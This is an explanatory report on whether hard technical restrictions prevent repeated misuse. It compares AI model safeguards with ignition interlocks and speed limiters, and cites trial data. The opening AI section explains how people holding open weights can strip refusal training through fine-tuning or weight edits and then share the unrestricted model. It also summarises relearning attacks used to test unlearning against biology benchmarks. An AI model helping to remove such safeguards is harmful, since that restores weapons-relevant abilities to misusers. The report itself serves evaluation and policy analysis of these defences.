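# Whether hard technical restrictions can prevent repeated misuse of AI models that can be copied or retrained

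## Hard restrictions, model weights and retraining

A hard restriction is a technical measure that blocks an act, rather than a rule, penalty or warning against it. One example is a lock that keeps a drunk driver's car from starting. Engineers have built such measures into cars, trains, painkillers and film discs, with mixed results. AI developers now try to build something comparable into language models, the systems behind chatbots, so that a user who wants help with a biological weapon cannot get it. Language models are awkward to restrict because they are computer files. Some developers keep the files on their own machines, but others publish them, and then anyone can copy a model, train it further and pass on the result, with or without the restriction.

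### Blocking an act and deterring it

States mostly deal with harmful conduct by forbidding it and punishing enough offenders to deter others. Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, illustrates the alternative, which is to make the conduct harder, with an imaginary post office that collects letters in open wicker baskets. Nosy neighbours steal the letters. The legislature could raise the penalty or post an officer beside a few of the baskets, but with so many baskets and thieves, neither would achieve much. If it required steel boxes with hinged flaps instead, casual theft would mostly stop, because few people have the tools or skill to open one.

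Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be arrested, and Cheng cites studies in which that likelihood matters far more than the size of the penalty. In one line of laboratory research, a 50% probability of punishment had some effect and a 10% probability had almost none. Those figures may not apply to drivers or hackers. Still, someone who runs an AI model on a home computer is hard to observe, so the threat of punishment has little deterrent effect.

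Another legal scholar, Rich (2013), distinguishes in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* between telling people they "shouldn't" do something, which is deterrence, and ensuring that they "can't", which is a hard restriction. A camera at a traffic light is a deterrent even if it catches every offender, because the driver can still run the light. A device that senses the red light and applies the brakes is a hard restriction. Rich is concerned only with government mandates that bind everyone, but hard restrictions also include devices that a court orders for one offender and safeguards that a company builds into its own product.

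Most of these measures don't make violations strictly impossible. Cheng concedes that a thief with a lockpick or an acetylene torch will get into the steel box, but finds this tolerable because the police can concentrate on the small group of determined thieves who remain. Cheng also argues that such measures work best through central institutions, which are few in number, easy to find and have money to lose. Governments have had much more success making large employers withhold income tax from wages than pursuing small businesses and farmers directly. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers is a central institution in this sense, unlike ten thousand strangers who each have a copy.

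The same person may repeat a misuse, or other people may repeat it with the same tool, and a restriction can prevent one kind of repetition without preventing the other. Rich's example is the ignition interlock, a breath tester wired to a car's starter and the usual model of a hard restriction that works. A court orders one to stop a convicted driver from reoffending, while a mandate for all new cars would also aim to prevent first offences. With AI models, repetition by other people is the larger worry, because once somebody posts a method for getting harmful answers out of a model, anyone who has the same model can use that method.

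### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on the developer's servers, and users can only send requests to it. Anyone can download, run, change and share the weights of an open-weight model.

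There are several degrees of access in between. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, describes a scale that runs from models outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and programmable interfaces, to free download. Some developers of closed-weight models also let customers fine-tune them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A customer who does this through the developer's interface changes how the model behaves without getting a copy of its weights, and the developer can still see the requests and withdraw the service.

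Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, because no developer can recall every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual users, who may not know where else to look. But a motivated person needs only one copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix after publication. The developer of a closed-weight model can fix a flaw for every user with one change on its servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody switch to it, and a user who finds the flaw useful will keep the old file.

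Developers of both kinds of model rely heavily on refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), written at the AI company Reflection, explains that someone with the weights can therefore remove the refusals with a small fine-tuning run or a single edit to the model's internal workings.

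Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the knowledge itself out of the model. Unlearning edits a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or skills. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Researchers check whether either method has worked with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model on the missing subject and measure how much training it takes to bring the ability back. A safeguard that survives a lot of retraining or editing has high tamper resistance.

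### WMDP-Bio, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

All of this requires a way to measure what a model knows about biological weapons, preferably without publishing instructions for making them. Most researchers in the field use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover subjects that are closely related to the dangerous ones or lead up to them. One, for example, is about which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, a topic that also interests gene therapists.

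Li and colleagues had removed 122 biology questions from the public test as too sensitive to publish, and they used these as a private check. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence, though from two fairly small models, that scores on the public test reflect knowledge of the more hazardous material.

A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge a weapon-maker would need but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, one that scores well may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 77% on the chemistry part of the same test, also cautions that the questions do not show whether a model would help a user in conversation. The test measures knowledge, not refusal, so a model with perfect refusal training could get the same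 score as one with none.

Low scores on WMDP-Bio can also be misleading. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, without any knowledge of biology. They therefore put together a harder subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could guess from the answers alone. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 1,273 questions in the full set and reports scores between 78% and 86% for four open-weight models. A drop from 80% to 45% on the full set could mean that a model has lost nearly all its knowledge of the subject and is relying on test-taking tricks. Scores on the full set and the subset are not directly comparable.

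### When a restriction holds

Four things have to be true for a hard restriction to prevent misuse, whether in a car or in a model:

1. It covers the people who would do the harm.
2. It stays attached to the means of doing it.
3. Removing it is hard, or somebody notices.
4. No unrestricted substitute is at hand.

How widely a restriction is applied often depends on politics. In the 1970s, as Rich recounts, American regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that prevented driving until the occupants had fastened their seat belts. The public hated it, and Congress forbade the requirement. The device could not protect drivers of later cars made without it, however well it worked in the cars that had it.

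Whether a restriction stays attached to a model is more of an engineering question. A program that screens requests on a developer's server doesn't travel with the weights if they are copied elsewhere. Refusal training does, but a person who downloads the weights can remove it in private. Nobody inspects the files on that person's computer the way an inspector can check a car for a cut wire under the dashboard.

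Substitution means that a user switches to another car, drug, account or model that lacks the restriction. Bengio and colleagues discuss this as marginal risk, the risk that a new release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an equally capable model without safeguards is free to download, restricting the next one prevents very little misuse. Bengio and colleagues also warn that this reasoning can mislead, because each release can look harmless compared with the one before it while the small added risks accumulate.

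A simple formula puts the conditions together:

share of misuse prevented = coverage × effect while attached × (1 − share who switch to a substitute)

Coverage is the share of would-be misusers who face a working restriction when they act. Effect while attached is the share of their attempts that the restriction blocks. The last term accounts for people who are blocked and then do the harm by other means.

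In an invented example, thieves in a city steal 1,000 bicycles a year by cutting the locks with battery-powered grinders, and a manufacturer releases a grinder that runs only on registered building sites. If 40% of the thieves have the new grinder, the restriction works 80% of the time, and a quarter of the blocked thieves switch to bolt cutters, the restriction prevents 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 24%, of the thefts, which is 240 bicycles a year. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the restriction works 80% of the time, even though about three-quarters of the thefts would continue.

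The 24% figure assumes that the thieves with the new grinder are typical, and they may well not be. If the professionals keep their old machines, the 40% of thieves who have the new one might account for just 15% of the thefts, and the result falls to 9%. This matters for AI because the people most likely to accept a restricted model are those who never meant any harm. The thieves with the new grinder may also be quicker or slower than others to buy bolt cutters, so the switching term shouldn't assume they are typical either.

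In the formula, removing a restriction lowers its coverage. If half of the thieves with the new grinder learn to disable the lock-out, coverage drops from 40% to 20% and the number of bicycles saved drops from 240 to 120. But each thief has to take a grinder apart to do this, and some will fail or not bother. With an open-weight model, one capable person can remove the restriction once and upload the result. Thousands of others can then download an unrestricted model that is otherwise identical to the original, without needing the skill to modify it themselves.

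### Prevention and raised cost

Proud and Fram note that no change to a published model's weights can make it impossible to recover an ability, because a person with enough computing power can train a model from scratch. The practical aim is to make recovery as hard as possible without ruining related, useful skills.

In principle, AI safeguards are like the mailbox, which can also be cut open with a torch. Preventing an act differs only in degree from making it harder, so a safeguard on an open-weight model should be judged by how much money, computing time, data and skill someone needs to recover the blocked ability, and by who has those resources. Starting over is the most expensive route, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, copies ability without copying weights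 and can be cheaper. Fine-tuning is usually cheaper still. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own safeguards, they fine-tuned each model for about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, using some 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text. A small company could do that, as could a fair number of individuals.

Proud and Fram turn the idea into a test with a budget for the attacker, a ceiling for the dangerous ability and a limit on damage to other skills. The safeguard passes if the model stays below the ceiling after every attack within the budget, in every question format, and the damage to other skills stays within the limit. Testing every attack is difficult because researchers can only try those they have thought of. A successful attack shows that the ability can be recovered with no more resources than that attack used. If all the attacks fail, one that needs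 fewer resources may still exist undiscovered, and a developer who has already published the weights cannot take them back when someone finds it.

The cost of recovery is also less of a deterrent when the result can be copied. If recovery took $10,000 worth of computing, that would deter nearly everyone acting alone. But if one enthusiast pays for it and shares the altered file, a thousand people can download it without paying for the computing.

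## Ignition interlocks for convicted drink-drivers

Researchers have tested ignition interlocks in randomised trials, so there is better evidence about them than about most hard restrictions. American courts and licensing agencies have used them widely on convicted drink-drivers since the 1990s, and some legislatures have since modelled speed-limiter laws on interlock laws. The device reduces reoffending while it is in the car, but most convicted drivers never have one fitted, and those who do can often use another car.

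### The device and ways to cheat it

Before starting the car, the driver blows into a sensor. A computer compares the alcohol in the breath with a threshold and prevents the engine from starting if the reading is too high or the driver gives no sample. Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, an entry in a register of crime-prevention programmes, gives the usual threshold as 0.02 grams per decilitre, a quarter of the usual American legal limit of 0.08.

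A single breath test would be easy to cheat, because a sober friend could blow into the sensor and then leave. The driver therefore has to give further samples on the road, generally every 10 to 15 minutes, with a few minutes allowed to pull over. These retests catch drivers whose friend has left and drivers who start the car sober and then drink while driving. They are less effective against a sober passenger who gives the samples or a driver who carries balloons of clean air. Newer devices photograph the person who blows, and some require the driver to hum while breathing out and respond only to that driver's voice.

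A driver can also disconnect the device, or tamper with its power supply, and start the engine without a test. Voas (2014), in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, explains that manufacturers added the data log to catch this. The log records every breath test and every engine start, so a start without a test stands out. Drivers typically bring the car in every 30 days for a technician to download the log and look for tampering. But the log doesn't block an untested start, and it is of little use unless an official reads it and acts on the violations.

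### Two trials in Maryland

Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* summarises a 2004 review of eleven controlled studies, only one of which assigned drivers at random. *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses*, published by Beck, Rauch and colleagues in 1999, reports that trial. Its 1,387 participants were Maryland drivers with several alcohol offences who had lost their licences and then got a medical board's approval to drive again. For one year, 698 could legally drive only a car with an interlock. The other 689 got the state's standard terms, which banned driving after any alcohol and usually required regular visits to a probation monitor.

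During that year 17 drivers in the interlock group and 46 in the control group committed an alcohol-related traffic violation:

- Interlock group: 17 ÷ 698 = 0.02436, or 2.4%
- Control group: 46 ÷ 689 = 0.06676, or 6.7%
- Relative risk: 0.02436 ÷ 0.06676 ≈ 0.36

A relative risk of 0.36 means 64% fewer reoffenders. The estimate is imprecise because the trial had only 63 reoffenders, and the 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.63 corresponds to a reduction of between 37% and 79%. The programme kept about 4 drivers in 100 from a recorded violation, or one for every 24 assigned to it. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* (2017) gives a much more favourable estimate of one for every three to eight devices, but it assumes that half of all drivers would otherwise reoffend.

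The 64% is the effect of the whole programme, although Cochrane describes it as the effect while the device was in the vehicle. Only 57% of the interlock group had the device installed, and 7% had it for just part of the year. Fewer than half of these drivers got it in the first month. Another 23% had no car and signed a promise not to drive one without an interlock, and 14% never complied and stayed suspended. Beck and colleagues counted all of them as members of the interlock group, since comparing only the cooperative drivers with the controls would have undone the randomisation. At most two of the 158 drivers who only signed the promise reoffended, a lower rate than among drivers with the device. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the restricted licence, or simply having no car, contributed to the effect.

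Violations also understate drunk driving. Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a person would have to drive drunk at least 200 times to be arrested once. The undercount affects both groups, so the ratio may still be about right, but the shares of drivers who actually drove drunk are higher than 2.4% and 6.7%.

The second trial was larger but found a smaller effect. Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions*, followed 1,927 Maryland drivers with at least two alcohol violations. The state assigned 944 of them to an interlock programme for two years, during which their risk of a new offence was 36% lower than that of the controls, little more than half the reduction in the first trial.

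Rauch and colleagues blame the licensing agency. In the first trial, its staff watched the drivers closely and suspended those who broke the rules. By the second, the staff had changed, and although the interlocks still logged violations, almost nobody acted on them. Drivers disconnected the device, refused retests or blew over the legal limit again and again without penalty, and at the end the agency sent participants a letter congratulating them on completing the programme. Enforcement of drink-driving laws may also have changed between the trials, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

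### The New Mexico comparison

Most other studies compare drivers who got an interlock with drivers who didn't, without assigning anyone at random. Roth, Voas and Marques (2007) studied 437 repeat offenders in New Mexico who had an interlock for an average of 322 days. Police rearrested 11 of them (2.5%) for drink-driving in that time, compared with 1,017 of 12,554 offenders without the device (8.1%) over an equivalent period. This is a reduction of 69%, or 65% after Roth and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups.

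Interlocks were an optional sentence in New Mexico at the time, so judges may have chosen them for people they trusted, and the people who went through with installation may have been keener to stay out of trouble. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the records. Selection could also make interlocks look less effective than they are. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, a summary of evidence for an American public health task force, notes that interlock groups in such studies tend to be older and richer, but also to drive more and to have more or worse offences. Across 13 studies the median reduction in rearrests was 67%, which is reassuringly close to the first Maryland trial's figure, though the second trial shows how much results can vary even within one state.

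### After removal

Drivers in the first Maryland trial could have the device removed after a year. In the following year, 3.5% of the remaining interlock group and 2.6% of the controls reoffended, a difference that could be due to chance. The Cochrane review found no evidence in any of its studies that the benefit lasted after the device was removed. *Effectiveness of ignition interlocks for preventing alcohol-impaired driving and alcohol-related crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) added four newer studies and also found that rearrests returned to the level of the comparison groups. This paper, the Community Guide's own review, includes the Cochrane studies, so the two reviews largely share their evidence.

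Some later evidence suggests that part of the effect lasts after the interlock is removed. WSIPP's *Ignition interlock devices for alcohol-related offenses* (2014), an analysis by a research institute of the Washington State legislature, estimates that the effect is 38% smaller after removal than during installation. The analysis draws on only four studies, two of which are the Maryland trials. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice cites two studies that found some lasting effect. One is the second Maryland trial, in which the interlock group had a 26% lower risk of offending in the two years after the programme. The other followed 929 offenders with interlocks in Nova Scotia, but its 326 controls had all turned down a voluntary interlock, and the programme included compulsory counselling, which may account for the result. The ministry rates the evidence for an effect after removal as inconclusive.

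The Maryland trials deserve the most weight because they were randomised, but their results point in opposite directions. Roughly pooling their results from after the interlocks were removed, with more weight on the larger trial, gives about 18% fewer reoffenders, with a 95% interval from 37% fewer to 5% more. A small lasting benefit is possible, especially after two years with the device instead of one, but the evidence is too uncertain for a state to rely on it.

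Interlocks probably have little effect after they are removed, because drivers can comply with them without drinking less. Voas describes a Canadian study that measured traces of alcohol in the blood, hair and urine of 300 offenders when they joined an interlock programme and again when they left. They had learned to avoid blocked starts but were drinking as much as before. Drivers can do this by drinking on evenings when they don't need the car, and once the device is gone they no longer have to plan around it.

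Voas and several colleagues also interviewed 153 convicted drivers in New York State. According to a summary on Newswise, a press-release service, driving after drinking fell by 82% between the arrest and the installation of the interlock, then by a further 58% while the interlock was in the car. After the interlock was removed, driving after drinking rose to about the level just before installation, which was still lower than before the arrest. If the drivers' own accounts are reliable, the arrest and what followed it seem to have had a more lasting influence than the interlock.

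The interlock's log of blocked starts helps identify the drivers most likely to reoffend. Among nearly 20,000 first offenders in Florida, those with more blocked starts reoffended more often after the device was removed. Some states therefore keep the device in the car until the driver has gone several months without a blocked start, though Voas cautions that the benefit of these extensions is unproven.

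### Evaluations since 2020

The most informative recent evaluation is *Preventing Driving Under the Influence (DUI)* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem Tov, 2026), which used a 2019 change in California law. The state began to require interlocks for repeat offenders and drivers who had injured someone in 54 counties, and ended a stricter pilot scheme covering every convicted drink-driver in the other four. Relative to those four counties, installations in the 54 rose by about 25 percentage points and reoffending fell. By scaling the change in reoffending to the change in installations, Hedin and colleagues estimated that fitting an interlock within two years of an arrest reduces new drink-driving arrests by 17% and alcohol-related crashes by 25%.

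These effects are much smaller than 64%, probably in part because the two years start at the arrest and so include months before the driver had the device and, in some cases, months after it was removed. The Maryland drivers had also applied for a licence and convinced doctors that they were recovering, which most people arrested for drink-driving haven't done. Including first offenders doesn't explain the gap, because an earlier report for the state, *An Evaluation of an Expansion of the Use of Ignition Interlock Devices* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem-Tov, 2024), found the largest reduction in new arrests among them. It also found that the law as a whole had only a modest effect on reoffending, because statewide installation rose only modestly.

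The expired pilot is a useful test of laws that cover all offenders. According to Hedin and colleagues, the state's motor vehicle department found no sign that ordering interlocks for all offenders reduced reoffending in the four counties. Drivers who complied reoffended much less, but they had more crashes, possibly because the device let them drive when their licenses would otherwise have been suspended.

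A more favourable national study, *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021), compared states and years from 2001 to 2019. States whose laws covered all offenders had 26% fewer drivers over the 0.08 limit in fatal crashes than states with no interlock law, according to NORC, Fell's research institute. States whose laws covered only repeat offenders had 9% fewer.

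Blocked starts alone seem unlikely to produce a drop of 26%. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that 35% to 40% of drinking drivers killed in crashes had an earlier drink-driving offence. Using the higher estimate, if a fifth of such people had interlocks and the device prevented 64% of their fatal crashes, the total would fall by 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.64, or about 5%. The prospect of an interlock may deter people who have never had one, or the states that passed the broadest laws may also have been getting tougher on drink-driving in other ways.

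AAA's *All-Offender Ignition Interlock Laws* (2025), a map from the American motoring association, shows that only 12 states and the District of Columbia require every convicted drink-driver to install an interlock in order to drive or to get an unrestricted licence back. Another 22 states have a weaker law, and 16 have none.

### From 64% to 16%

If a quarter of convicted drivers are in an interlock programme that prevents 64% of their repeat offences, the formula for the share of misuse prevented gives 0.25 × 0.64 = 16%. The formula's last term, for people who switch to a substitute, is unnecessary here because Beck and colleagues counted violations in any car, so their 64% already accounts for switching.

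The quarter is an approximation. Newswise reports that about a quarter of convicted drink-drivers are sentenced to install an interlock, but some never do, and Voas puts installation at 20% in 2013. The calculation also assumes that the drivers in the programme would otherwise have reoffended as often as everyone else, that the programme lasts for the whole period in question, and that officials enforce it as strictly as they did in the first Maryland trial. Other figures from the studies give lower results:

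| Share of offenders covered | Reduction among them | Repeat offences prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64% (first Maryland trial) | 16% |
| 25% | 36% (second Maryland trial) | 9% |
| 25% | 17% (California, new arrests) | 4% |
| 13% (median in the Community Guide's studies) | 64% | 8% |

Campaigners tend to quote the number of blocked starts. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) counts over 335,000 in the United States in 2025 by drivers at or above the legal limit. This is evidence that the devices stop cars, but it doesn't measure how many drunken journeys they prevent, because one driver may try several times in an evening and some blocked drivers find another way to drive.

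### Refusing the device and using another car

Offenders often have a choice between an interlock and a suspended licence, and only 10% to 20% choose the interlock. The interlock would let them drive legally, but Voas cites research in which up to 80% of suspended drivers kept driving, and the police rarely catch them because an officer needs a reason to stop a car before checking the licence. A driver who ignores a suspension pays no interlock rental and can drive after drinking. In New Zealand the rental alone was NZ$150 to NZ$175 a month in 2017. Of 11,692 eligible offenders there in one year, 228 received an interlock sentence, and only half of those got the interlock licence.

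Courts have also been reluctant to order interlocks. Hedin and colleagues report that judges failed to order them in most cases where an early California law required it, partly because many offenders didn't own a car and partly because judges thought others couldn't afford the device. In Washington State, some drivers apparently avoided the requirement by pleading guilty to reckless driving instead.

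Offenders are more likely to install an interlock when the alternative is harsher. When courts in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, put offenders who didn't install an interlock under electronically monitored home confinement, compliance reached nearly 75%, compared with about 50% across the state. Even then, an offender can claim to have no car. A court can't order an interlock installed in somebody else's vehicle, so the offender may drive a car registered to a spouse or friend, or an unregistered one.

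Drivers who do have an interlock can also use another car. In a New Mexico sample that Voas cites, police rearrested 1.9% of interlock drivers for drink-driving in a car without the device. These drivers made up 76% of the interlock drivers who were rearrested, which implies that only about 0.6% of the sample were rearrested in a car that had one. If the 8.1% rearrest rate in the study by Roth and colleagues is a fair guide to what would have happened without interlocks, the device prevented more than 90% of offences in the cars fitted with it, but about a quarter of those offences moved to other cars. This calculation is rough because the drivers were not assigned at random and some would have used another car anyway. Still, it suggests that switching cars is a bigger problem than beating the breath test.

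Technicians can check the odometer at service visits and report a car with suspiciously low mileage, but Voas found it unclear whether anyone acts on the reports. Some courts instead use an ankle bracelet that detects alcohol through the skin. The offender wears it in any car, but it reports drinking to the authorities, usually the next day, and cannot stop the car from starting.

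## Speed limiters for repeat speeders

American states have begun to order speed limiters for the worst speeders, much as courts order ignition interlocks for drunk drivers. The best evidence for the devices comes from New York City's fleet, where they cut serious speeding by about two-thirds. That result may not carry over to convicted speeders, who can often borrow a car without a limiter, whereas city employees drive whatever vehicle their agency assigns them.

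### Finding the limit and enforcing it

Trucking companies have used speed governors for decades. A governor set to 65 mph keeps a truck below 65 everywhere, so it doesn't stop the truck from doing 60 on a 25 mph street. Intelligent speed assistance applies the local limit instead. It finds the car's position by satellite and looks up the limit on a digital map, reads the road signs with a camera, or combines the two.

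Speed assistance systems differ in what they do when the car reaches the limit. *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2015), a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, describes some that only display the limit or sound a warning, which the driver can ignore. Others make the accelerator pedal push back, but the driver can still speed by pressing harder. The strictest cap the car's speed however hard the driver presses, and only these are hard restrictions. The European Union has required speed assistance in every new car sold since July 2024, but a system that only warns the driver satisfies the rule.

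American laws for offenders require a device that caps speed. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which a driver pressed the accelerator fully. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. The device cannot brake, however, so a car may exceed the limit downhill or just after entering a slower zone. According to VASAP's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP) Client Portal*, a guide for drivers in the Virginia programme, the device also doesn't enforce the changing limits in school zones and at roadworks.

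Errors in the map or the satellite position can also make a limiter apply the wrong speed limit. Hurd (2026), in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*, reports that some devices in Virginia have placed a car on the wrong road. The device could then hold a car on a 65 mph highway to the 35 mph limit of the street alongside.

Most of these devices therefore have an override, which briefly removes or raises the cap so the driver can merge into fast traffic or get out of danger. New York City's vehicles have a dashboard button that removes the cap for 15 seconds. Drivers in Virginia can go 5 mph over the limit for 30 seconds, up to twice between starting the engine and switching it off. Washington State will allow three overrides a month, according to Land Line's *Lawmakers bet on tech to put the brakes on dangerous driving* (2025).

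A speed limiter that drivers can override freely achieves little, because during an override only the ordinary threat of a ticket restrains them. SWOV reproduces Carsten and Tate's estimates of the effect of fitting every car with speed assistance based on fixed limits. A limiter that drivers couldn't turn off would prevent 37% of fatal crashes. Adding an off switch would cut that to 19%, barely more than the 18% for a system that only gave advice. These are best-case figures from simulation studies, and they assume that drivers don't compensate by taking other risks. An off switch is also a much bigger loophole than a 15-second button.

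### New York City's fleet

In 2022, New York City began fitting some of its fleet of more than 28,000 vehicles with speed limiters that employees cannot switch off. In *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) compared 270 of these vehicles with 270 without limiters over the 60 days before and after each device was activated. The study was not randomized, but the researchers matched almost every pair by make and model, and most pairs by year and city agency as well.

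The devices intervened at 11 mph over the limit, so the main measure was the share of time that vehicles spent above that threshold. Because heavy traffic often makes speeding impossible, the researchers counted only the time when a vehicle was moving at 5 mph below the limit or faster, which was about a fifth of all driving time. In the vehicles with limiters, the share above the threshold fell from 3.17% to 1.14%, a reduction of 64%. In the other vehicles, it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. If the vehicles with limiters would otherwise have followed the same trend, the limiters reduced the share by about 67%.

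Drivers spent as much time as before driving up to 11 mph over the limit, where the limiter doesn't intervene. This makes it more likely that the limiter caused the drop in faster speeding, since a general campaign for careful driving would probably have reduced milder speeding too.

The effect varied with the type of road:

| Speed limit | Time more than 11 mph over, before | After | Reduction |
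|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.70% | 0.35% | 50% |
| 30 mph | 3.47% | 1.58% | 55% |
| 35 mph | 13.56% | 4.86% | 64% |
| 40 mph | 9.09% | 4.20% | 54% |
| 45 mph | 4.29% | 0.98% | 77% |
| 50 mph | 5.38% | 0.98% | 82% |

On a 25 mph street, a driver can reach 36 mph, 44% over the limit, before the device intervenes. On a 50 mph road, the driver can reach 61 mph, 22% over. The allowance is therefore proportionally largest on the streets where people walk and cycle, although speed cameras and traffic lights had already made serious speeding rare there. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest testing a cap set at a fixed percentage above the limit.

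They also studied 130 vehicles with a history of camera tickets or speeding alerts. After the city fitted these with limiters in July 2024, the share of time they spent above the threshold fell by 49%. The researchers call this result preliminary because it covers only 30 days on either side of installation, and these vehicles had no comparison group. The city had also picked the vehicles for their bad records, which tend to improve later even without intervention. The records track vehicles rather than drivers, so a "habitual speeder" here may be a pickup truck that several employees share.

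Other fleets have had similar experiences. *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, draws on accounts from 13 fleets and six other organisations or experts. Speeding and related violations declined across the fleets with active limiters, and drivers who had been wary of the device became more accepting. Most of the fleets corrected map errors within a day, and sometimes within 15 minutes. This evidence is weaker than the New York comparison because it rests largely on fleet managers' reports, and managers who chose to install limiters may favour them.

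### Laws for dangerous drivers

Lawmakers have drawn on the New York result. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4948*, the state's new speed-limiter law, cites a 64% reduction in speeding, although the figure applies only to speeding by more than 11 mph. Six American programmes had reached the following stages by late 2026:

| Place | Who must have a limiter | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Drivers convicted of reckless driving above 100 mph, unless the court suspends the licence; courts can order it for some other offences | July 2026 |
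| Maryland | High-risk drivers with a history of extreme or repeated speeding | Pilot from October 2026 |
| Washington, D.C. | Drivers convicted of aggravated reckless driving | Expected by the end of 2026 |
| New York City | Owners of vehicles with 16 speed-camera violations in 12 months | City still setting up a pilot |
| Illinois | Drivers with two convictions in 12 months for going at least 26 mph over the limit, if they want to drive legally during the suspension | January 2028 |
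| Washington State | Drivers convicted of crimes involving excessive speeding, or with several violations that include it | January 2029 |

The dates for Maryland and Washington, D.C. come from Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (2026), which also reports that Georgia's governor vetoed a bill for street racers. But Hurd lists Georgia among the states preparing a programme. California's governor vetoed a broader but milder bill that would have required new cars to warn speeding drivers.

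The first results come from Virginia. According to Hurd, who relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, about 100 drivers had the device by early November, and one had already got into trouble for tampering with it. Four months of data on 100 drivers is too little to measure reoffending. Offenders seem willing to accept the limiter, since they tend to choose it over a licence that covers only commuting, whereas most drink-drivers who can choose between an interlock and a suspended licence choose the suspension.

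New York's law requires owners to keep the limiter for 12 months after a first offence, 24 months after a second within ten years, 36 months after a third within 15 years, and indefinitely after a fourth. Owners who don't install the device face fines and can then lose the vehicle's registration. Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul's 'Stop Super Speeders' Proposal* (2026) puts the number of drivers with such records at roughly 15,000. The original bill set the threshold at six speed-camera or red-light tickets and would have covered about 150,000 drivers statewide, so negotiations cut the coverage by about nine-tenths.

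In Illinois, two qualifying convictions within a year lead to a 12-month suspension. The driver can wait for it to expire, or end it early by driving with a limiter for six months without breaking the programme's rules. After a second suspension, the driver can get the licence back only by driving with a limiter for 12 months without breaking the rules. From the third suspension on, this period is 24 months.

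### A Dutch trial with serious speeders

The closest thing to a test on offenders took place in the Netherlands in 2011, when the transport ministry was considering limiters as a penalty. ERTICO's *Technolution develops Speed Monitor and Speed Lock* describes the equipment and the search for 80 "speedy" test drivers. The speed lock always held the car to the limit. The speed monitor at first displayed the limit, then switched on the lock if the driver kept speeding.

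In *Intelligent speed assistance for serious speeders*, van der Pas, Kessels and colleagues (2014) found that both devices had a huge effect while they were on, lowering drivers' average speed and reducing speeding. But drivers often pressed the emergency button to override the cap, and once the devices were off, they showed little sign of having learned anything. Interlocks have much the same weakness after removal. In a companion paper, *The pros and cons of Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, van der Pas, Kessels and colleagues (2014) judged the equipment too easy to override and warned that a programme for offenders would need a substantial back office.

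SWOV adds that the participants became much less alert to speed limits, which may help explain why the effect did not last. Drivers who rely on the device don't need to watch for signs. Other motorists also tailgated and overtook the participants more often.

These drivers had agreed to take part and were not under a court order. Drivers who were might try harder to defeat the device, or might behave better because they could be jailed for tampering. The American programmes have at least restricted the override. Virginia limits how long it lasts and how much extra speed it allows, and Illinois requires the companies that service the devices to record the date, time and duration of each use. These records will matter only if officials act on them, and by the second Maryland interlock trial officials had largely stopped acting on such records.

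### Suspended licences and borrowed cars

The first Maryland trial also found a 64% reduction, but that figure and New York's measure different things. The Maryland researchers counted each person's violations in any car, while the New York researchers tracked vehicles, so an employee who drove a city sedan slowly and then sped home in a private car would have counted as a success.

That hardly matters to the city, which wants its own vehicles driven safely. It owns them, tracks them in real time and can tighten a limiter's settings remotely if a driver misuses the override. In Cheng's terms, the city is a central institution. A state that orders a limiter for a convicted driver doesn't control that driver's car or the other cars the driver could use.

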